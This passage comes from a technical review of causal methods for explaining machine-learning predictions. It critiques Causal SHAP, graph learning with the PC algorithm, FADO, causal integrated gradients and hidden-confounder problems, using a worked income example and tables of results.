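They apply this to a version of the bank that follows its rules only most of the time, checking 20% of women and 90% of men. Alice's gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Without the witness, the order reverses, with 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit. The ranking therefore depends on whether the analyst lists the failed check as a possible witness. The published figures multiply separate averages for the two runs, although the definition scores each pair of runs together. Scoring them together gives 0.39 for gender and 0.30 for credit, so gender still ranks above credit.

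This calculation skips the first step of an ordinary counterfactual and draws the noise from the whole population, so Alice's scores also cover cases in which the bank did check her credit. Analysts who know more can restrict the noise to match what they know. Urbaniak and colleagues do this for an old puzzle about a traveller in the desert, in which one enemy poisons his water and another empties his canteen. If forensic evidence shows that he drank first and died of cyanide, the poisoner scores 1/3 and the other enemy 5/24.

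They then make the poison fatal only 10% of the time, and the poisoner's score falls to 5/24 because the new model has one more variable that can serve as a witness, which changes the weights in the average. The lower score matches the intuition that an unreliable method deserves less blame, but the 10% never enters the calculation, because they fix the noise so that the dose was fatal. A perfectly reliable poison, described with the same extra variable, would also score 5/24. Scores from models with different numbers of variables are therefore not comparable, though rankings within one model may be.

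The sampling method's clearer gain is speed. On a family of test problems, the exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while the sampling method handled at least 73 within an hour. It identified the right cause more than 85% of the time for problems of up to about 60 variables, and its results matched those of actual causality on all ten checks in a synthetic model. But it also needs a full causal model with equations, a requirement that Wachter and colleagues set out to avoid.

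### From single inputs to concepts

All of these methods assume that people can interpret the features. For images the features are pixels, and the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision is usually too faint to see. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers already called such changes adversarial perturbations, and that the altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones. They conclude that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original input.

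Working with concepts is one way to meet that demand. Oesterle and colleagues describe an approach by Sani and colleagues (2021), who learn a causal structure over high-level features, such as red wing feathers or a curved beak for a bird classifier. The approach allows hidden common causes between the features and the classifier's output, but it explains which concepts matter to the model in general, not why the model gave a particular answer. A counterfactual for one photograph would also need equations linking the concepts. Changing the bird's beak might leave its feathers the same, while changing its species would change both beak and feathers.

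Concepts inside a network can also form causal chains, and because causation is not always transitive, a method can miss some of them. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list, keeping only the internal features that changed the model's answer. One of these features responded to sequences in general, and it appeared in their diagram with no causes. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activity as the outcome instead of the answer, and found a chain in which some features detected particular numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing sequences. The earlier analysis had left these out because it kept only features that affected the final answer. Including every such local cause would make the diagram too large to read, so Mueller recommends testing explanations on different kinds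 of text and keeping the causes that hold up.

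## Applying causal attribution to real datasets

The income example came with its graph and equations, but anyone explaining a hospital's or a bank's model usually has neither. Critics also argue that causal models are too simple for real data. Borland, Wang and Gotz (2024), in *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations*, point out that a healthcare dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of variables, while most causal graphs cover only a few and so miss many real interactions. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2025), in *Does the Model Say What the Data Says?*, add that the graph is often unknown, confounding is hard to address and the approach requires a lot of computation. *Shapley Sets* (2023) repeats an argument that the need for a causal structure limits the adoption of both asymmetric and causal Shapley values.

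These complaints mix several problems that distort the scores in different ways and have different remedies.

### Reversing one arrow

In the income example, f = E + 2R, where E is education and R is job role. As the first section showed, reversing the arrow from status (S) to education leaves the fit to the data unchanged but lowers the total effect of status from 1.9 to 0.8. It also raises the effect of education from 2.2 to 2.6, because education now also affects f through status.

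Heskes and colleagues made the same point with four graphs for two features. With three features, there are six causal orders to choose from, and each gives a graph that fits these data perfectly. The table shows how much the average prediction rises when one feature is set to 1:

| Causal order | Status | Education | Job role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, education, job role (original) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
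| Status, job role, education | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Education, status, job role | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Education, job role, status | 0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Job role, status, education | −0.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Job role, education, status | 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the rows, but knowing that status means the family a person was born into does help, because status must then come first. Both orders that begin with status give it an effect of 1.9, but the effect of education is still uncertain (2.2 or 1.0).

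The ambiguity depends on the noise being normal. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) note in *FADO* that if the equations are linear and the noise terms are independent but not normal, the data determine the causal directions. Real data are rarely exactly normal, but detecting a small departure from normality can take many cases.

### Learning the graph from data

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard way to learn a causal graph. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line if the two variables are independent after conditioning on some set of the others. It then works out the direction of the remaining lines where it can. If A and B are both linked to C but not to each other, and C was not in the set that made them independent, then C is a collider and both arrows must point into it. Further rules add any directions that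 follow, and the other lines stay undirected.

Suppose we give the algorithm unlimited data on status, education, job role and income, where income is E + 2R plus noise. It would correctly remove the line between status and income, because they are independent given education and job role. It would then find no colliders and draw no arrows.

With less data, the algorithm could also remove a line that should stay. Among people with the same job role, status and education have a correlation of only −0.14, because conditioning on their common effect almost cancels the positive influence of status on education. With 100 people, a test at the usual 5% level would miss this correlation about seven times in ten, and the resulting graph would then wrongly show no direct effect of status on education.

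### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine graph learning with Shapley values. Their method has five steps:

1. The PC algorithm learns a graph of the features and the target, which is the real outcome that the model predicts.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, considers the fully directed graphs that are compatible with the result and estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Causal SHAP uses the mean strength.
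3. For each feature i, the method multiplies the strengths along every route to the target and adds up the routes. This gives a total effect Wᵢ and a weight γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σⱼ|Wⱼ|.
4. The method computes each feature's contributions as for causal Shapley values, using linear regressions of the features on their direct causes, and multiplies them by γᵢ.
5. It rescales the scores so that they sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

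A feature's weight is the same in every order, so its final score is its causal Shapley value for the learned graph, multiplied by γᵢ and by a factor common to all features.

The weighting in Causal SHAP counts the strength of a cause twice. Suppose education and job role are independent, and an applicant has E = R = 1. Setting education to 1 raises the average prediction by 1, and setting job role to 1 raises it by 2. Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all give these scores. Causal SHAP multiplies them by weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which gives 1/3 and 4/3. After rescaling, the scores are 0.6 and 2.4, which are no longer the effects of any intervention.

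Rescaling can even reverse the signs of the contributions. An applicant with E = 3 and R = −1 has contributions of 3 and −2 and a prediction of 1. The weighted contributions are 1 and −4/3, which sum to −1/3. To make them sum to 1, the method multiplies both by −3, giving education a score of −3 and job role a score of 4, so her excellent education appears to have counted against her.

If the model's coefficient for education rose from 1 to 1.2, education's score would fall further, to −14.4. Ng and colleagues prove that a feature's score cannot fall when the model depends on it more, but their proof covers only the scores before rescaling. They say it is easy to see that the result also holds after rescaling, but this example shows that it does not.

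In the original income example, the scores are close to the causal Shapley values because the three total effects are similar. The scores for status, education and job role are 0.79, 1.34 and 0.88, compared with causal Shapley values of 0.85, 1.25 and 0.90. The weights also remove features that have no causal route to the target. This is useful for studying the target but misleading for auditing a model, since a model may depend heavily on such a feature.

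### What the Causal SHAP experiments tested

Ng and colleagues used two synthetic datasets of 1,000 cases each. In the first, smoking and stress raise both lung cancer risk and coffee consumption, but coffee does not affect the risk. In the second, diet and sleep affect body mass index, which affects both cardiovascular risk and mental health. The reference scores come from applying SHAP to only the features that have a causal path to the target and no causes among the other features.

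| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Shapley Flow | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 2.16 | 5.94 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.91 |
| Coffee | none | 0 | 1.95 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Diet | 0.55 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Sleep | 3.64 | 2.24 | 0.32 | 3.93 | 0.04 |

Causal SHAP has the smallest overall error on both datasets. The published "RMSE" for lung cancer is a sum of squared errors for five of the six methods, but this does not affect the ranking. Still, the lung cancer comparison hardly tests the weights, because the reference score for stress is close to zero. If smoking and stress had each contributed 3, weighting by their true effects would have changed the scores to 3.75 and 2.25. The second comparison also leaves out body mass index, the only direct cause of cardiovascular risk.

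Both graphs also suit the PC algorithm, which recovered them correctly. Each contains two independent causes with a common effect, the pattern that lets the algorithm determine the direction of arrows.

The real datasets covered irritable bowel syndrome (368 people and 31 features) and colorectal cancer (22,901 people and 21 features). Nobody knows the correct attributions for these, so Ng and colleagues used an insertion test. The test gives a model the features one at a time, from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and measures how well the model separates patients from healthy people. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the best competitor 0.8589. On cancer, they scored 0.6271 and 0.6263. The spread over five runs was about 0.02, so these differences mean little.

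A more basic problem is that the insertion test rewards features that predict well. Coffee would do well on it if smoking were missing from the data. The experiments also omit a comparison with causal Shapley values, which would show whether the weights help. Ng and colleagues say that causal Shapley values require a complete graph, but Heskes and colleagues' method accepts a partial causal order.

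On the bowel data, the PC algorithm learned the graph in 0.26 seconds and IDA took 1.56 seconds, while computing the scores took about six minutes.

### Averaging over candidate graphs

IDA produces a set of possible effects, one for each compatible graph, and Causal SHAP reduces them to a mean. FADO also averages, but it learns to do so from simulations. Flaxman and colleagues generate random structural causal models, simulate a table of data from each, and train a neural network to predict the effects of interventions from the table. For each feature, the network estimates

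τᵢ = { E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] } / (standard deviation of Y)

where Y is the real outcome and the features are standardised. Nobody has to supply a graph. The assumptions are in the choice of simulated models instead, because with perfect training the output is the average effect over all models that could have produced the table, weighted by how probable each one is.

As the table grows, this average converges to the right answer if the data determine the effect, and otherwise to a mix of the possible effects. If the simulations treated the six orders in the income example as equally likely, the estimated effect of status would settle at about 0.75 per unit, which is not the effect under any of the six. A range is more informative here, since "between −0.1 and 1.9" shows that the data don't determine the effect. Adding the fact that status comes first narrows the range to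 1.9.

Flaxman and colleagues tested the network on new simulated models with five features and 512 rows. For linear models without hidden confounders, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95. Hidden confounders lowered it to 0.74, compared with 0.60 when simple correlations were used as the estimates. They also raised the average error for features with no effect from 0.02 to 0.17. The test models came from the same families as the training models, so accuracy on real data could be lower.

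### Measuring the cost of a wrong graph

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a known causal graph and measured how the attributions changed in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Like integrated gradients, their method moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values. It splits each feature's movement into the part predicted from its direct causes and a remainder. A feature gets credit for the direct effect of its own remainder and for the changes it produces in the features it directly causes.

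For an applicant whose status (S), education (E) and job role (R) all equal 1, with a baseline of zeros, status scores 1.3, education 1.7 and job role 0. The basic formula follows only one step between features, so it assigns the 0.6 that flows along S → E → R → f to education, and status scores less than its total effect of 1.9. An extended version follows two steps.

The graph came from Dyngen, a program that simulates gene activity in single cells. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed, and a good attribution would rank the genes that drive development first. A score of 100 means a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. With the correct graph the method scored 97.8. The next table shows the scores after changes to the arrows among the driving genes:

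| Share of arrows changed | Arrows removed | Arrows reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more damage than removing half of them. The income example shows why an analyst unsure of an arrow's direction might leave it out. Without S → E, the effect of status is 0.8, the same as when the arrow is reversed, but education keeps its correct effect of 2.2.

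False arrows did little harm, and Michiels and colleagues suggest this is because their strength in the fitted equations is close to zero. I doubt this carries over to the mistakes people make. The experiment added arrows at random, whereas an analyst usually draws a false arrow because two features are correlated. If a hidden common cause produced the whole correlation of 0.8 between education and job role, a false arrow from education to job role would get a strength of 0.8 and raise education's estimated effect on the prediction from 1 to 2.6.

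### Causes that nobody recorded

The SHAP package's documentation contains a warning about hidden common causes. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription service and train a model to predict who will renew. The model's eight input features include discounts, advertising and reported bugs, but not how much each customer needs the product or how many bugs they encountered.

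According to the SHAP values, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts are less likely to. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely, and a discount makes it slightly more likely. The misleading patterns arise because customers differ in how much they need the product. Customers who need it more use it more, so they find and report more bugs. The sales team gives its largest discounts to customers who seem uninterested.

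A causal graph of the eight recorded features would not correct this, because any estimate of the discount's effect would still come from the confounded data. Advertising is easier. It has no effect on renewal, but SHAP gives it a positive one because the company advertises more to heavy users and to people with a recent upgrade. Both of these causes are in the data, so Dillon and colleagues can adjust for them with double machine learning:

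1. Predict advertising from its possible confounders.
2. Predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the unexplained part of advertising predicts the unexplained part of renewal.

They find no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same procedure cannot reliably estimate the discount's effect, because its first two steps leave out the customer's need for the product. The company could instead give discounts to randomly chosen customers, so that discounts would not depend on need.

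When an experiment is impossible, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, points to existing methods for this. The income example shows how it could work for attribution. Suppose nobody recorded status, and let b be the causal effect of education on job role, so that hidden causes account for the remaining 0.8 − b of their correlation. For an applicant with E = R = 1, the causal Shapley values are then

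education: 1 + b

job role: 2 − b

If b can be anything from 0 to 0.8, the score for education is between 1 and 1.8, and the score for job role is between 1.2 and 2. Education ranks first if b is above 0.5, which means hidden causes account for less than 0.3 of the correlation. In the original model, status accounts for 0.2, so the correct scores are 1.6 for education and 1.4 for job role. An analyst who never measured status could still defend ranking education first by arguing that family background is too weak to account for 0.3 of the correlation.

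*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses graphs that allow for hidden common causes to separate features that may cause a prediction from those that may only be associated with it. This is less precise than a numerical score, but it goes no further than the data can support.

### Features that influence each other

Education leads to better jobs, and some employers pay for further education, but an acyclic graph can contain an arrow for only one of these effects. Suppose that status plays no part, education and job role each raise the other by 0.5 per unit, and their noise terms have equal variance. The correlation between education and job role is again 0.8.

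| Assumption | Effect of education on f | Effect of job role on f |
|---|---|---|
| Each influences the other | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Education causes job role | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Job role causes education | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Neither acyclic graph gives the right effects, and the first also gets the ranking wrong.

Borland and colleagues note that some causal graphs allow cycles. Heskes and colleagues' equilibrium assumption also permits mutual influence, but it would give education an effect of 2.6 here. Separating the features by time is safer. Education at 25 can affect a person's job at 30, which can affect her education at 35, so the graph has no cycle. This requires repeated measurements, which many datasets lack.

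Gene regulation involves feedback, but Michiels and colleagues' method requires an acyclic graph, so its scores cannot reflect any feedback loop as a whole. For real cells, they derived the graph from OmniPath, a database of known biological interactions.

### Pixels and words

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley method does not apply directly to images because a column for one pixel, unlike a column called "education", does not mean the same thing in every example. Suppose a pixel gets brighter with its neighbour in half of the photographs and darker in the other half. A single linear equation for all of them would give the arrow between the two pixels a strength of zero, although they are strongly related in every photograph. Text has the same problem if the features are word positions, since the fifth word may be "not" in one sentence and "bank" in another.

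*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that even a perfect causal model of pixels would not help people unless somebody translated it into concepts they understand. One existing method, TCAV, measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a prediction, but the user has to propose the concept first. Karimi wants methods that jointly discover concepts and the causal relations between them.

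Sani and colleagues already learn such relations for images, and Salgado and colleagues mention research on how linguistic properties of a text affect outcomes such as sentiment. Working with concepts gives the columns a stable meaning, but an analyst still has to find the arrows between the concepts, and a concept that nobody thought of can still be a hidden common cause.

### Testing without a correct answer

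Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations or from data with a published graph, because researchers need a correct answer to compare with. The tests have also involved few features. According to Michiels and colleagues, the original study of causal Shapley values used seven, and Aas and colleagues' largest real example had 28.

Michiels and colleagues ran a simulation with known effects and up to 1,000 features. Their method ranked the features that have no causes almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values came close but took hours instead of minutes. Both methods used the true equations, so this part of the study doesn't show how they perform when the analyst has to guess the equations.

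Their test on real data is closer to ordinary practice. A neural network predicted whether a blood cell had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein involved in immune responses, and the analysis used the approximate graph from OmniPath. The method ranked regulators that respond to interferon well above other genes, with an enrichment score two to three times as high as those of integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. But the list of responsive regulators was uncertain because it came from another inferred network. When the researchers instead looked for genes whose activity differed between exposed and unexposed cells, the two methods without a graph did better. Michiels and colleagues explain that regulators often change little themselves, which is plausible, but it means that which method does best depends on the test.

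Another possibility is that the method simply favours genes near the top of the graph. Michiels and colleagues checked this in the simulated cells by looking at six developmental transitions, each driven by different genes. Their method ranked the right genes highly for all six, while DeepSHAP did so for two and integrated gradients for none. A fixed preference for genes near the top of the graph could not easily produce that result.

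Randomised experiments provide a more reliable way to check attribution scores. Flaxman and colleagues include data from a real marketing experiment, on which a standard SHAP analysis gave a high score to a feature that leaked the outcome. But an experiment shows the true effect only of what the researchers randomised, so checking a whole list of scores would take many experiments.

### A rough graph or none

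Zapata Gonzalez accepts that nobody can confirm a causal graph of real data is exactly right, but he argues that this should not discourage people from using one. Decisions made without a graph rest on assumptions too, just unwritten ones. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model, partly because such models are so hard to build. But anyone who reads their changes to single inputs as real-world advice is assuming a causal model with no arrows between the features.

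The income example allows a rough comparison between assuming no arrows between the features and assuming a wrong order. With no arrows, the effects of status, education and job role are 0, 1 and 2, while the true effects are 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0, an average error of 1.03. Of the five wrong orders in the first table, three do better, with average errors of 0.50, 0.69 and 0.77. The other two do worse, at 1.30 and 1.34. Both put job role first, which implies that a person's job determines the family she was born into. People can rule out these orders by common sense, but an algorithm given only the data cannot. A rough graph therefore helps most when it records something people know, such as the order of events.

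Karimi makes the stronger claim that researchers disagree about explanations because they have not tried to find the causal model behind the data, and he offers two theorems in support. His first theorem is that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions. His second is that the true model is also necessary, because any other model gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

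The second theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is nearly its conclusion. It also does not show that a wrong model will give a wrong answer to the particular question an analyst is asking. For example, an analyst who reverses the arrow between education and job role still gets the correct total effect of status.

Karimi describes the true model as an ideal to approximate, and he recommends starting from partial knowledge and letting users correct the graph. He also argues that approximate models are likely to be useful because usually only one causal mechanism changes when circumstances change. If employers stopped favouring applicants from privileged families, for example, an analyst could delete the graph's arrow from status to job role and predict that the effect of status would fall from 1.9 to 1.1, without waiting for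 new data.
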